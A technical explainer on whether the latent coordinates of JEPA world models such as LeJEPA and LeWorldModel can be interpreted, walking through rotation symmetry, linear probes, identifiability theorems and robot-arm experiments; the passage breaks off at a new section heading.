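# Whether the internal coordinates of JEPA and other latent world models can be interpreted

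## How JEPA learns a latent space, and what private coordinates would be

A joint-embedding predictive architecture (JEPA) is a neural network that learns from unlabeled images or video by predicting one part of a recording from another. It turns both parts into vectors, often a few hundred numbers long, and predicts the second vector from the first, whereas an image generator predicts pixels and a language model predicts words. Each vector is a latent state, and the space of these vectors is the latent space. Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, proposed the design in 2022 as the core of a "world model", a component that predicts how a scene will develop, including how it would respond to a robot's actions.

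A JEPA predicts representations instead of pixels because most pixel detail is unpredictable and unimportant. Dawid and LeCun (2023), in *Introduction to Latent Variable Energy-Based Models*, point out that a network forced to give one prediction for an image learns to output a blurry average of all the possible outcomes. They add that decisions rarely depend on every detail. A JEPA can drop the position of each leaf on a tree and keep the path of a moving ball.

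The drawback is that the latent numbers have no fixed meaning. A pixel value is the brightness at a known place, and a word has a dictionary definition, but the meaning of the seventeenth number in a latent state depends on how training turned out. Whether outsiders can read such a state involves four questions that people often confuse. For the position of a cup on a table, they are whether the state contains it, whether the direction that encodes it is one of the axes, whether finding that direction takes labelled examples, and whether the model uses the information when it predicts.

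### Encoder, predictor, target, loss

I-JEPA, the image model of *Self-Supervised Learning from Images with a Joint-Embedding Predictive Architecture* (2023), is a simple example of a JEPA. For each photograph, the training program picks four target blocks, each covering 15 to 20 per cent of the image, and one large context block, from which it removes any overlap with the targets. The encoder turns the remaining context into latent vectors, one per small patch. A second network, the target encoder, processes the whole image, and the program keeps the output vectors that belong to the target blocks. The predictor takes the context vectors, together with markers for a target block's position, and predicts that block's vectors. The loss is the squared distance between the predicted and target vectors, averaged over the blocks, and involves no comparison with pixels. Gradient descent adjusts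 the encoder and the predictor to reduce this loss.

The position markers are one example of a variable that describes how the second input relates to the first. The predictor in *Revisiting Feature Prediction for Learning Visual Representations from Video* (2024), which introduced the video model V-JEPA, receives such a variable. In a world model for robots, the variable is the action. *LeWorldModel* (Maes, Le Lidec and colleagues, 2026) encodes the video frame at time t into a latent state z(t), feeds z(t) and the action a(t) to the predictor, and penalises the squared distance between the predictor's output and z(t+1), the encoding of the actual next frame.

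Write f for the encoder, p for the predictor, x for the context and y for the target, and leave the extra variable out. The loss for one pair is then

‖p(f(x)) − f(y)‖²

*V-JEPA 2* (Assran, Bardes and colleagues, 2025) sums the absolute errors (an L1 loss) instead of the squared errors.

### Collapse

The loss in this formula is exactly zero if f maps every input to the same vector and p outputs that vector, but the model has then learned nothing. Balestriero and LeCun (2025), in *LeJEPA*, call this complete collapse. They distinguish it from dimensional collapse, in which the latent states differ but all lie in a subspace of few dimensions. A model that reconstructs its input is much safer from complete collapse, because no decoder can rebuild two different photographs from the same vector. JEPA has no decoder, so it needs another way to prevent collapse.

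I-JEPA, V-JEPA and V-JEPA 2 rely on a slowly updated target encoder. Its weights θ′ are a running average of the encoder's weights θ, and *DT-JEPA* (2026) writes the update as θ′ ← αθ′ + (1−α)θ. With a typical α of 0.996, each training step moves the target encoder 0.4 per cent of the way towards the current encoder. A "stop-gradient" also blocks the gradient from flowing through the target, so training cannot lower the loss by moving the target towards the prediction.

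This recipe works in practice, but nobody has a satisfying explanation of why. The constant solution still has zero loss, but training tends not to reach it. Bardes, Ponce and LeCun wrote in *VICReg* (2021) that there was no clear understanding of how such methods avoid collapse. Five years later, Maes and colleagues still call the theory limited, because the updates do not in general minimise any well-defined objective. This is a problem for engineering and also for interpretation, because it is hard to derive what a latent space must look like without such an objective.

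The other approach writes the requirement into the loss. VICReg, which trains an encoder on pairs of differently cropped and recoloured versions of one image, has three terms:

- an invariance term, the mean squared distance between the two embeddings of the same image;
- a variance term, which for each coordinate j adds max(0, 1 − s_j), where s_j is the standard deviation of that coordinate over the batch, so that a coordinate stuck at one value incurs a penalty;
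- a covariance term, the sum of the squared covariances between different coordinates, so that they do not all store the same thing.

LeJEPA goes further and prescribes the whole distribution of latent states. Its regulariser, SIGReg, pushes them towards an isotropic Gaussian, a bell-shaped cloud with the same spread in every direction. Testing the cloud's shape directly is impractical in hundreds of dimensions, so SIGReg projects each batch onto random directions and uses the Epps–Pulley test to measure how far each projection is from a one-dimensional bell curve. This works because, by a theorem of Cramér and Wold, two distributions are the same if all their one-dimensional projections match. Balestriero and LeCun illustrate the test on an X-shaped cloud with unit variances and zero covariances, which would pass VICReg's variance and covariance terms even though an oblique projection shows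 that it isn't Gaussian.

LeJEPA justifies its choice of a Gaussian by how well quantities can be read from the latent state. If nobody knows in advance which quantities people will want, unequal spread is a liability, because some quantity will lie along a direction with little variance, where a regularised linear readout estimates it badly. For nearest-neighbour and kernel readouts, LeJEPA proves that the isotropic Gaussian is the unique best choice under a fixed total variance and some smoothness conditions. LeJEPA therefore has a kind of readability built in, which is equal in every direction and favours no set of axes.

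### From LeCun's proposal to LeWorldModel

LeCun's 2022 position paper, *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence*, proposed a design for a complete agent. As Dawid and LeCun summarize it, the agent has modules for perception, action, cost and short-term memory, a configurator that switches between tasks, and a world model whose proposed building blocks are JEPAs stacked in a hierarchy. I-JEPA applied the idea to still images in 2023, and V-JEPA applied it to video in 2024. V-JEPA 2 scaled it to more than a million hours of internet video and encoders of up to a billion parameters. Assran and colleagues then froze that encoder and trained a new action-conditioned predictor on less than 62 hours of robot video, which was enough to plan grasping movements for robot arms in two laboratories. Other models train the encoder and predictor together from raw pixels. PLDM, an earlier model of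 this kind, needed a seven-term loss derived from VICReg. LeWorldModel needs only two terms, the prediction error and SIGReg, and its roughly 15 million parameters can be trained on one graphics processor in a few hours. AMI Labs, the Paris company LeCun launched after leaving Meta, aims to commercialize this line of research. It raised $1.03 billion in seed money, according to the Financial Express article *AI godfather Yann LeCun’s AMI Labs raises $1 billion funding*.

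LeWorldModel's branch is easier to analyse because the model minimises an explicit loss that researchers can prove things about. V-JEPA 2, which is much larger and trained on real footage, depends on the running-average recipe, so evidence about it has to come mostly from experiments.

### What the loss leaves open

Suppose training has reached zero loss, so that p(f(x)) = f(y) for every pair. Pick any invertible matrix A. Replace the encoder f by Af, and replace the predictor p by A∘p∘A⁻¹, which undoes A, predicts as before, and applies A again. The new prediction is

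A p(A⁻¹ A f(x)) = A p(f(x)) = A f(y)

and A f(y) is precisely the new target. The loss is still zero. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Social-JEPA*, prove this for matrices, and the argument never uses the fact that A is linear. Any invertible map φ will do, with encoder φ∘f and predictor φ∘p∘φ⁻¹, provided the networks are expressive enough to represent both. At zero loss, then, the prediction objective fixes the latent space only up to an arbitrary invertible distortion, which is to say that it fixes almost nothing about the coordinates.

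Real models never reach zero prediction error, which narrows the choice of coordinates a little because a linear transformation A can then change the loss. If the original prediction error is a vector e, the transformed model's error is Ae. Zhang and colleagues show that the new loss lies between the old loss times the square of A's smallest singular value and the old loss times the square of its largest (the singular values are the factors by which A stretches space in different directions). Halving every latent coordinate cuts the squared error to a quarter, so shrinking the latent space is enough to lower the prediction loss alone, and shrinking it all the way is collapse. The only linear maps that leave the squared error exactly unchanged for every possible error are those that preserve all lengths, which are rotations, reflections and combinations of the two.

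SIGReg still allows the rotations. An isotropic Gaussian is the same in every direction, and SIGReg draws its test directions uniformly, so rotating the embeddings does not change their expected score. Planning allows them too, because LeWorldModel's planner searches for the action sequence whose predicted final state is closest to the encoding of a goal image, and a rotation preserves that distance. A LeWorldModel with rotated coordinates would therefore have the same expected loss and, in principle, choose the same actions.

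V-JEPA 2's absolute-error loss is a partial exception. An error of (1, 0) gives a loss of 1, but rotating it by 45 degrees turns it into (0.71, 0.71) and raises the loss to 1.41. When the error is nonzero, this loss is therefore lower on axes that concentrate the prediction errors in few coordinates, and there is no obvious reason why those should be the axes a person would name.

The symmetry is a property of the loss, but training also depends on the architecture, the optimiser and penalties on large weights, all of which have biases that could favour one rotation over another. Zhang and colleagues note, for example, that penalties on large weights discourage extreme rescalings. The derivation shows only that low loss alone is not enough to conclude that a given axis means something.

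### A cup and a knife

Two variables are enough to see what a rotation does. A cup and a knife slide along a rail, the cup at position c and the knife at position k. One model stores c on its first axis and k on its second. Another stores

u = (c + k)/√2 and v = (c − k)/√2

which is the same plane turned by 45 degrees (and reflected). With the cup at 3 and the knife at 1, the second model holds u ≈ 2.83 and v ≈ 1.41. It has lost nothing, since c = (u + v)/√2 and k = (u − v)/√2. Prediction is no harder: when the cup moves one unit to the right, u and v each rise by about 0.71. And if c and k are independent with the same bell-curve distribution, so are u and v.

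Suppose an engineer edits the state by raising u by 1. The cup moves to 3.71 and the knife to 1.71, a shift of about 0.71 each. An engineer who had taken u for "the cup axis" would have moved the knife by accident. The mistake is natural because u alone accounts for half the variance of the cup's position (an R² of 0.5) when the two positions are independent and have equal variance, but it also accounts for half the variance of the knife's position.

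A linear probe can still recover the cup position after a rotation. To fit one, a researcher freezes the encoder, collects frames for which the true cup position is known, and uses least squares to find the weighted sum of latent coordinates that best matches those labels, often with a small penalty on large weights. For the second model, the fitted weights are 0.71 and 0.71, and the probe recovers c exactly. The same method works for every rotation R, because if weights w predict a quantity from z, then weights Rw give the same predictions from Rz with the same penalty. Probes are routine in this field. The I-JEPA paper reports that a linear classifier on frozen features from one of its larger encoders classifies 79.3 per cent of ImageNet images correctly. This shows that a linear classifier can recover the categories from the features when it has a large labelled training set, but it is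 not evidence about individual axes.

A good probe also isn't evidence that the model uses what the probe reads. The predictor's output might not depend on the cup at all. Testing for use means changing the state and watching how the prediction changes. For a pure rotation, the direction that reads the cup's position is also the direction that moves the cup and nothing else. For other linear maps, even a perfect probe can give the wrong direction for the edit. Suppose a model stores c + k on its first axis and k on its second, where c and k are the positions of the cup and the knife. The probe for the cup subtracts the second axis from the first, so its weights are (1, −1). Adding that vector to the state moves the cup by 2 and the knife by −1. The correct edit for the cup alone is (1, 0).

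### Three senses of "private"

The phrase "private coordinates" covers at least three situations, and they obstruct different kinds of reading.

The mildest case is a rotated set of axes. *SplitJEPA* (2026) observes that a rotation preserves distances, covariance and the isotropic predictive structure, but can mix two groups of variables that one wants to keep apart. *DSReg* (2026) distinguishes between recovering each world variable individually, up to relabelling and sign, and recovering the full set only up to a rotation. It also explains that older results on individual recovery do not carry over to JEPAs because they relied on reconstruction, which a JEPA gives up. A linear probe trained with labels still works on rotated axes, but one can no longer interpret the coordinates one at a time or change one quantity by changing one number. Rotation often makes it harder to find the named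 variables without labels too, but not always. If the cup moves often and the knife hardly at all, the two directions can be identified by how much their pace differs.

"Private" may be the wrong word for the coordinates in this example, where u is the midpoint of the two objects times √2 and v is the gap between them divided by √2. A physicist might prefer these quantities, and they are unhelpful only to someone who wants to move the cup.

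Nonlinear scrambling is more serious. Suppose a model stores c on one axis and k + c³ on the other. The map is invertible, so the two axes together still fully determine the knife's position. But if c and k are independent standard Gaussians, the best linear probe for the knife explains only one seventh of its variance. A nonlinear probe can recover the rest, but its success is harder to interpret because the probe may be computing something the encoder did not. V-JEPA 2 scores 77.3 per cent on Something-Something v2, a benchmark of everyday hand movements, using a four-layer attentive probe. This score is therefore better evidence that motion information is present than that it is linearly encoded.

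SIGReg would penalise this scrambling, since k + c³ is far from Gaussian, but it would miss others. For example, if each point in a round Gaussian cloud is rotated about the centre by an angle that grows with its distance from the centre, the cloud stays exactly Gaussian, but straight lines across it become spirals. The prediction term is also needed to exclude such twists. *When Does LeJEPA Learn a World Model?* (2026) proves that, under certain assumptions about the world, the two terms together rule out every scrambling except a rotation. Outside those assumptions, the Gaussian target can do harm. *Beyond Gaussian Worlds* (2026) considers a robot arm with two joints, whose pair of angles forms a closed, doughnut-shaped surface, and argues that a target with the wrong geometry can force the encoder to distort that surface.

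In the third sense, a latent direction might be private because it tracks something useful for prediction that people have never named. Even if the axes were perfectly separated and linear, a labelled probe wouldn't help, because nobody would know what label to use. Methods that translate a language model's internal states into words from its own vocabulary would fail for a similar reason. Theorems about rotations don't address this case. Researchers can still study such a direction by comparing scenes where it is high with scenes where it is low, changing it to see which predictions move, or looking for a formula in quantities that do have names. Someone shown u without an explanation would face the same problem until they thought of adding the cup's position to the knife's.

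## A proof that LeJEPA recovers the world's variables up to a rotation

A model trained with only a prediction loss can scramble its latent space nonlinearly, which a linear probe cannot undo. In May 2026 David Klindt, Yann LeCun and Randall Balestriero proved that LeJEPA avoids this in one idealised kind of world. Their paper, *When Does LeJEPA Learn a World Model?*, has four theorems. The first is that the best possible encoder outputs a rotation of the true world variables, so a linear probe with enough labels could read each variable exactly. The other three cover non-Gaussian variables, imperfect training and planning.

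### The assumptions

Let z be the list of N world variables, such as the positions of a cup and a knife. A camera turns z into an observation x = g(z), where g is unknown and may be very nonlinear, and the encoder f turns x into a latent state. Klindt and colleagues study the combined map h = f∘g, which takes the world variables to the latent state, and ask when h must be linear.

LeJEPA trains on pairs of related observations, for instance two frames of one video. Call the world variables behind the second frame z′. The theorems assume three things about such pairs:

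- The variables are independent of each other, and each one changes independently of the rest.
- The variables have the same distribution in both frames (stationarity).
- Each variable's new value is some function of its old value plus random noise that does not depend on the old value.

The independence assumption already excludes a cup that knocks a knife aside. For the main theorem, the authors also assume that every variable follows a standard bell curve and changes by the rule

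z′ = ρz + √(1−ρ²) η

where η is fresh Gaussian noise and ρ, a number between 0 and 1, is the correlation between the two frames. The variable drifts back towards zero while the noise pushes it around, and the factor √(1−ρ²) keeps its variance at 1. All variables share the same ρ.

The paper gives two reasons for assuming a bell curve. It assumes the least structure for a given mean and variance, and quantities that matter for a task are often sums of many small effects, whose distribution tends towards a bell curve. The paper acknowledges that these are "arguments rather than evidence". The linear rule for z′ is another modelling choice. A rule that flips the sign of z whenever z lies between −1 and 1 would also preserve the bell curve, but the proof does not cover it.

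The learner minimises the average squared distance between h(z) and h(z′), under the constraint that the latent states form an isotropic Gaussian. The theorem therefore assumes that SIGReg has fully succeeded. LeJEPA compares the two latent states directly, without a predictor.

### Why nonlinear coordinates cost more

Each latent coordinate has variance 1 under the constraint, so its average squared change from one frame to the next equals 2 minus twice its correlation between the two frames. Minimising this change therefore means maximising the correlation, and the proof reduces to finding which functions of z are most correlated between frames.

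Take a single variable. The function z itself has correlation ρ. The simplest nonlinear function with mean zero is z² − 1. Given z, the expected value of z′² − 1 is

ρ²z² + (1−ρ²) − 1 = ρ²(z² − 1)

so this function has a correlation of only ρ². The functions z, z² − 1, z³ − 3z and so on are the Hermite polynomials, and the pattern continues: the polynomial of degree d has correlation ρ^d. Any function of z with finite variance is a sum of these polynomials, and polynomials of different degree are uncorrelated with each other, both within a frame and across the pair. If w_d is the share of a latent coordinate's variance at degree d, the coordinate's total correlation is therefore

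w₁ρ + w₂ρ² + w₃ρ³ + …

The shares add up to 1 and ρ is less than 1, so the sum is at most ρ, and it equals ρ only if the coordinate is linear. The same argument works for many variables, where a product such as z₁z₂ has degree 2.

Suppose ρ is 0.9 and 20 per cent of a coordinate's variance is quadratic. Its correlation is 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.81 = 0.882, compared with 0.9 for a linear coordinate. Its loss is 2 × (1 − 0.882) = 0.236, which is 18 per cent more than the linear coordinate's 0.200. A distortion that passes SIGReg would raise the loss slightly more, because a sum of linear and quadratic parts is never exactly Gaussian, so some of the nonlinear variance would have to come from higher-degree terms.

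At the optimum, every latent coordinate is therefore a weighted sum of world variables. The coordinates must also be uncorrelated with variance 1, so the weights form a rotation Q and h(z) = Qz. Every rotation gives the same loss, so the objective doesn't determine which one is learned. *DSReg* tries to remove this ambiguity. The latent states also change by the same rule as the world variables, with the same ρ.

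SIGReg alone cannot detect a twist in a Gaussian cloud, but the argument covers this case. When Klindt and colleagues scrambled two Gaussian variables with such a twist, the trained encoder undid it, because the twist had lowered the correlation between paired frames.

The proof relies on the assumption that the world's variables are Gaussian. It requires the latent states only to have unit variance and be uncorrelated, not to be Gaussian themselves. In a Gaussian world, VICReg's variance and covariance terms would therefore work as well as SIGReg.

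The paper also includes a check of its proofs in Lean, a program that verifies logical steps. The check assumes several classical results as axioms, including the ρ^d rule, so it covers the reasoning that connects those results but not their proofs.

### Other distributions, unequal speeds and imperfect training

By the second theorem, no other distribution will do within this class of worlds. For any independent variable with noise of constant strength, the function that changes most slowly over time is monotonic: it rises throughout or falls throughout. An encoder that extracts it keeps the variable's values in the right order but may stretch some ranges and squeeze others. To see when there is no stretching, write p for the variable's density, K for the strength of the noise and λ for a positive constant. A slowest function φ must satisfy

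K[φ″ + (log p)′ φ′] = −λφ

For the straight line φ = z, with the variable centred at zero, the equation becomes K(log p)′ = −λz. The log density is then a downward parabola, so the density is Gaussian. SIGReg's full constraint allows a shorter argument. A rotation of non-Gaussian variables is not Gaussian, so it would not match the Gaussian target.

In practice, linear recovery seems to get only slightly worse when the variables are not quite Gaussian. In experiments that varied their distribution from heavy-tailed to flat, recovery was best at the Gaussian, but SIGReg kept it high over a wide range around that point.

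When variables change at different speeds, the encoder can leave one out, which is worse for a reader than a rotation because no probe can recover a variable that the state does not contain. An appendix to the paper derives the condition for avoiding this, which is that the fastest variable must change less than twice as fast as the slowest, with speed measured as −ln ρ. Suppose the cup's position has a correlation of 0.99 between frames and the knife's has 0.95. The square of the cup's position then has a correlation of 0.99², or about 0.98, which is still higher than the knife's. If the latent state has two coordinates and the loss constrains only their covariance, the encoder does best by storing the cup's position and its square, and omitting the knife's position. Klindt and colleagues observed this substitution in trained encoders.

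The third theorem covers training that stops short of the optimum. Let δ be the excess of the alignment loss over the best value for a linear encoder with the same variance, and let ε measure how far the latent covariance is from the identity. With D = δ / (2ρ(1−ρ)), some rotation of the world variables matches the latent state with a mean squared error of at most

D + (ε + D)²

In the example above, δ is 0.036 and 2ρ(1−ρ) is 0.18, so D is 0.2, which equals the share of variance that was nonlinear. With ε at zero, the bound is 0.24. The denominator, 2ρ(1−ρ), shrinks as ρ approaches 1. At ρ = 0.999 it is about 0.002, so the latent space can be heavily distorted even when the excess loss is tiny. Among the trained encoders, the alignment gap predicted recovery much better than the covariance error did, so a developer without labels can monitor the alignment gap.

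This theorem relaxes the requirements on training but still assumes a Gaussian world, and its proof uses the same Hermite expansion as before. The paper therefore reads too much into the theorem when it says the guarantee "degrades gracefully" if the assumptions do not hold exactly.

These results all describe the optimum with unlimited data. *A Generalization Theory for JEPA-Based World Models* (Cui, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) addresses finite data. It derives a bound that connects JEPA pretraining error to planning regret, the amount by which the resulting plans fall short of the best ones. In this analysis, the number of latent dimensions controls a trade-off between approximation error and sampling error.

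### Planning in rotated coordinates

The fourth theorem shows that if h(z) = Qz and the cost of a state does not change under rotation, a planner working in the latent space finds the same best action sequence, at the same cost, as one working with the true variables. Formally, the cost must satisfy ℓ(Rz, a) = ℓ(z, a) for every rotation R, state z and action a. LeWorldModel's planner minimises the distance to an encoded goal image, which meets this condition because the goal rotates along with the state.

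A cost that singles out one variable does not qualify. In the earlier example, the model's first axis holds u = (c + k)/√2, where c and k are the positions of the cup and the knife, so a cost of u² penalises (c + k)²/2. The planner will minimise this correctly, but an engineer who meant to penalise only the cup's position has written the wrong cost, and that error is serious in a safety constraint. Klindt and colleagues list quadratic costs in the learned coordinates among their applications, and note that such a cost "silently corresponds" to a different one in the true variables.

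The planning theorem also assumes that the effect of each action on the latent state is known. A real system has to learn these effects, and the theorem does not guarantee that it will.

### Tests with known variables

The largest tests used between 2 and 4,096 Gaussian variables, scrambled by an invertible neural network. A linear readout of the scrambled observations explained roughly three quarters of the variables' variance. A linear readout of LeJEPA's latent state had an R² above 0.999 for every size up to 2,048. The encoder's architecture mirrored the inverse of the scrambling network, so it could always represent a perfect solution. The result is good evidence that training finds such a solution when one is available, but not that an ordinary vision network can invert a real camera.

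At 4,096 variables, R² fell to 0.663. Raising the batch size from 256 to 1,024 restored it to 0.9994 in three runs, so the training set-up caused the failure, not the theorem. The paper attributes the drop to a batch smaller than the number of dimensions, which gives a covariance estimate without full rank. This explanation is incomplete, because 256 is also smaller than 2,048, where recovery was nearly perfect, and 1,024 is smaller than 4,096. The paper does not determine the batch size at which recovery returns.

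The theorems also assume that the latent state has exactly as many coordinates as the world has variables, which nobody can ensure for real video. With eight true variables and fewer than eight outputs, the encoder kept as many dimensions as it had outputs and dropped the rest. With too many outputs, the result depended on the scrambling. In one setting, the surplus dimensions mostly shrank to nothing. In the two-variable spiral, the encoder filled them with nonlinear functions of the same two variables, though a linear probe could still recover the variables themselves. A linear probe might therefore recover every variable from a JEPA with hundreds of coordinates, even if many of its latent directions correspond to none of them.

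World models such as LeWorldModel also have a predictor, which LeJEPA lacks. Adding one to LeJEPA made almost no difference in tests with eight variables: R² was 0.989 without a predictor, 0.987 with a linear one and 0.988 with a small neural network. The paper contains no proof for either kind of predictor. An expressive predictor could in principle absorb a nonlinear distortion of the encoder without changing the loss, and the paper's only evidence that this does not happen is experimental.

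Whether this danger is real probably depends on noise. In the Gaussian world, even a perfect predictor cannot predict the noise η, and the Hermite expansion puts its squared error at 1 − ρ^(2d) for a component of degree d. At ρ = 0.9 that is 0.19 for a linear coordinate and 0.34 for a quadratic one, so the linear encoder should still have the lower error. In a noiseless simulator, the current state and the action fully determine the next state. A flexible enough predictor then reaches zero error whatever invertible distortion the encoder applies, so a distortion that preserves the Gaussian does not increase the loss. The theorem therefore gives little assurance about a robot model trained on deterministic simulations.

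Nobody has a list of the true variables for natural photographs, so Klindt and colleagues fitted linear probes for yes-or-no attributes that people had annotated in ImageNet-X, a labelled collection of ImageNet pictures. On the nine attributes with enough data, LeJEPA's average balanced accuracy was 0.677, compared with 0.5 for guessing. DINOv2, an encoder with far more training data, reached 0.656, and a random projection of the raw pixels reached 0.555. LeJEPA's lead is small, and the comparison favours it somewhat. They probed the 64 numbers that LeJEPA's loss acts on, but cut the other encoders down to their 64 leading principal components, which they say removed proportionally more from two of LeJEPA's rivals. The results show that some annotated attributes are linearly decodable, but not that the encoder has recovered the variables behind a photograph.

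### The Reacher arm

The most informative test uses Reacher, a simulated robot arm with a shoulder and a wrist joint. The two joint angles fully determine each image, so the true variables are known, but the encoder has to find them from 64×64-pixel images. Klindt and colleagues gave the encoder a two-dimensional latent state and trained it on two kinds of data.

For the first kind, they drew the angles from the theorem's Gaussian process. R² rose from 0.67 at ρ = 0.3 to 0.95 at ρ = 0.9 and above. The second kind is closer to what a working robot would record. They took the angles from 10,000 episodes in which a trained policy steered the arm, and paired frames 1 to 64 steps apart.

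R² can run in two directions here. Predicting the latent state from the angles tests whether the state is a linear function of the world variables, as the theorem requires. Decoding the angles from the latent state tests what someone with a probe could read. The two scores agree on the Gaussian data but differ widely on the goal-directed data:

| Frames apart | Latent state from angles | Shoulder from latent state | Wrist from latent state |
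|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.39 | 0.71 | −0.03 |
| 4 | −0.05 | 0.51 | 0.43 |
| 8 | 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.78 |
| 16 | 0.44 | 0.63 | 0.87 |
| 64 | 0.44 | 0.55 | 0.77 |

A negative value means that the readout did worse than always guessing the average.

The paper reports that total R², the first column of scores, never exceeds 0.5 in the goal-directed runs. By that measure the theorem's conclusion fails, since at most half of the latent state's variance is linear in the angles. The other two columns show how well the arm's pose can be read from the latent state, and those scores are much better. At a separation of 8 frames, a linear probe explains about 80 per cent of the variance of each angle, so the pose is still readable even though goal-directed data distorted the latent space.

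The separation between frames matters a great deal. Neighbouring frames are almost identical, with correlations of 0.999 or more. At ρ = 0.999, making a coordinate 20 per cent quadratic adds only about 0.0004 to the loss, so training barely favours a linear encoder. The joints' unequal speeds may also explain why the wrist is poorly decoded at short separations. Going by the correlations in the paper, the wrist changes about three times as fast as the shoulder at 4 frames and about twice as fast at 16, while its decoding score rises from 0.43 to 0.87. According to the paper, the goal-directed data violates several assumptions at once, so this experiment can't isolate any one cause. The test may also be a little unfair to encoders trained on the policy's poses, because the evaluation images always show Gaussian poses.

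To test planning, the paper draws a straight line in the latent space between a start image and a goal image, and looks up the nearest stored frame at each step along it. With the encoder from the Gaussian data, the arm's path through these frames was about as direct as a path computed from the true angles. With the encoder from the goal-directed data, the path took detours. The test involved no actions or learned dynamics, so it tests the latent geometry more than planning. Based on the Reacher results, the paper recommends collecting training data through exploration that resembles a random walk.

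### Worlds that are not flat

Reacher's joint angles don't fit the Gaussian assumption under any policy, because a joint returns to its starting position after a full turn. Directions in space have a similar problem. *Beyond Gaussian Worlds* (Léo Nicollier and colleagues, September 2026) extends the theory to variables that lie on curved surfaces. It assumes that the paired observations come from a random diffusion along the surface, and it requires the latent states to match the distribution of the true states exactly, whatever shape that distribution has.

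Three conditions make a world "linearly admissible" in this theory:

- The density of states has a Gaussian form restricted to the surface. If all points are equally far from the origin, this means that the states are spread uniformly.
- The surface curves in such a way that each coordinate of the surrounding space decays at one common rate under the diffusion.
- Those coordinates are the slowest-changing functions of the state, and no nonlinear function is equally slow.

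A flat Gaussian world and a uniform sphere both meet the conditions. The two joint angles of an arm also meet them if each angle θ appears as the pair (cos θ, sin θ), both circles have the same radius and all poses are equally likely. The main theorem is that in any world that meets the conditions, the optimal encoders are exactly the rotations and reflections that map the surface onto itself. Under some further technical conditions the converse also holds: if every optimal encoder is linear, the world must meet the conditions. The Gaussian is therefore unique only among flat worlds.

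On a sphere every rotation remains possible, but most rotations of four-dimensional space do not map the two-joint surface onto itself. Those that do can shift the zero point of an angle, reverse its direction or exchange the two joints, but they cannot blend the shoulder with the wrist. At the optimum, each joint therefore has its own pair of latent coordinates. This requires the developer to know in advance that the world consists of two circles and to give the model that target.

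Curvature can also make approximate recovery easier. At ρ = 0.9, the nonlinear function with the highest correlation reaches ρ² = 0.81 in a Gaussian world but only ρ³ = 0.73 on an ordinary sphere. The gap to the linear coordinates is nearly twice as large on the sphere, so the same excess loss permits only about half as much nonlinear distortion. This advantage disappears as the number of dimensions grows.

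Nicollier and colleagues tested all nine combinations of three worlds and three targets, using rendered images. When the target matched the world, linear readouts of the true state reached an R² of 0.995 for the Gaussian world, 0.998 for the sphere and 0.996 for the two-joint arm. The arm's figure covers only the five successful runs out of ten. The other five averaged about 0.60, probably because some encoded only one of the angles. The failed runs also had visibly higher alignment loss, so a developer could have spotted them without labels.

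With a Gaussian target, the readout fell to 0.669 for the sphere and 0.493 for the arm. The reverse scores stayed near 1, so the latent state was almost a linear function of the true state but had lost part of it. Reacher's goal-directed data showed the opposite pattern. Much of the loss may come from the Gaussian target having only two dimensions, while the sphere has three coordinates and the arm has four. A linear encoder that keeps two of three equal coordinates would score 0.67, and one that keeps two of four would score 0.50, almost exactly the measured scores.

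Their high-dimensional test is better evidence that the shape of the target matters in its own right. The state lay on a product of two spheres, with up to 128 degrees of freedom, and one of the Gaussian targets had as many coordinates as the true state. At 128 degrees of freedom, the matched target scored 0.967 and this Gaussian target scored 0.795. A different method of enforcing the Gaussian raised its score to 0.846, so the regulariser caused part of the gap, but most of it remained. The curved worlds in these tests all had uniformly distributed states and random diffusion. Nobody has yet shown that a matched target corrects the distorted latent space that Reacher's policy data produced.

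### What actions add

A robot also has a record of its actions between frames. Liu, Huang and Shi (2026), in *I Act Therefore I Am*, ask when this record is enough to recover the world variables individually. In their world, each variable's next value may depend on the other variables' previous values, the action and its own independent noise. This allows objects to affect each other, as when a cup pushes a knife. Their idealised training objective rewards latent states that make the next latent state likely given the action. It also rewards high entropy, which stops the encoder from discarding information.

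The theorem has two main conditions. The observation must determine the state, and the actions must change the dynamics in sufficiently varied ways. For d variables, the second condition requires 2d + 1 actions with linearly independent effects on the transition probabilities. Each action has a list of 2d numbers, the first and second derivatives of each variable's log transition probability. Subtracting one reference action's list from the other 2d lists must yield an invertible matrix. If these conditions hold, each latent coordinate at the optimum is an invertible function of exactly one world variable. This removes the rotation, but each coordinate may still be stretched, and labels are needed to tell which coordinate matches which variable.

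The idea is that each variable responds to the set of actions in its own way, and a mixture of two variables would show a blend of their responses. But the condition is hard to meet. With Gaussian noise, the second derivative for a variable is −1/σ², where σ is the size of its noise. If actions change where the cup and the knife go but never how uncertain their movements are, half of the numbers in the list are the same for every action, so their differences are zero and the matrix cannot be invertible. A deterministic simulator cannot meet the condition at all, because its transition has no density to differentiate. A robot could meet it if, for example, hard pushes made the objects' movements more uncertain than gentle pushes did.

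For their experiments, Liu and colleagues built A-JEPA, which predicts a mean and a variance for each latent coordinate and replaces the entropy term with a contrastive one. They scored it by pairing each latent coordinate with one true variable and averaging the strengths of the rank correlations, so 1 means a perfect one-to-one match. On synthetic data, the score rose from 0.86 with five different actions to 0.96 with fifty, and it fell when actions could change only the mean or only the variance. Both results fit the theory. However, the method is sensitive to tuning, since the score peaked when the weight on prediction was about 0.51 and stayed low for weights under 0.50.

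A-JEPA also matched individual variables better than LeWorldModel-style and PLDM baselines in four simulated visual environments, including Reacher. The paper does not verify the action condition in these environments, so the results show that the design helps in practice but do not confirm that the theorem explains why. In a further test, A-JEPA was trained on video of three robot types and predicted the latent states of two unseen types, with R² staying above 0.90 for 20 steps. This R² measures how well the model predicts its own latent states, which can be predictable even if they are not interpretable.

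PLDM, one of the baselines, gives the clearest example of a latent state that contains nearly all the information about the true state even though hardly any of its coordinates stands for a single variable. In the OGB environment, a benchmark for goal-directed control, a nonlinear decoder recovered the true state from PLDM's latent state with an R² of 0.989, but the one-to-one matching score was only 0.485. Rotation alone can lower this score considerably. For example, turning the cup and knife axes by 45 degrees reduces it to about 0.7 with no loss of information. Because the decoder was nonlinear, its R² doesn't show whether PLDM's latent state is only a rotated version of the true state, which a linear probe could recover, or is also distorted nonlinearly.

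## DSReg and methods that separate individual variables

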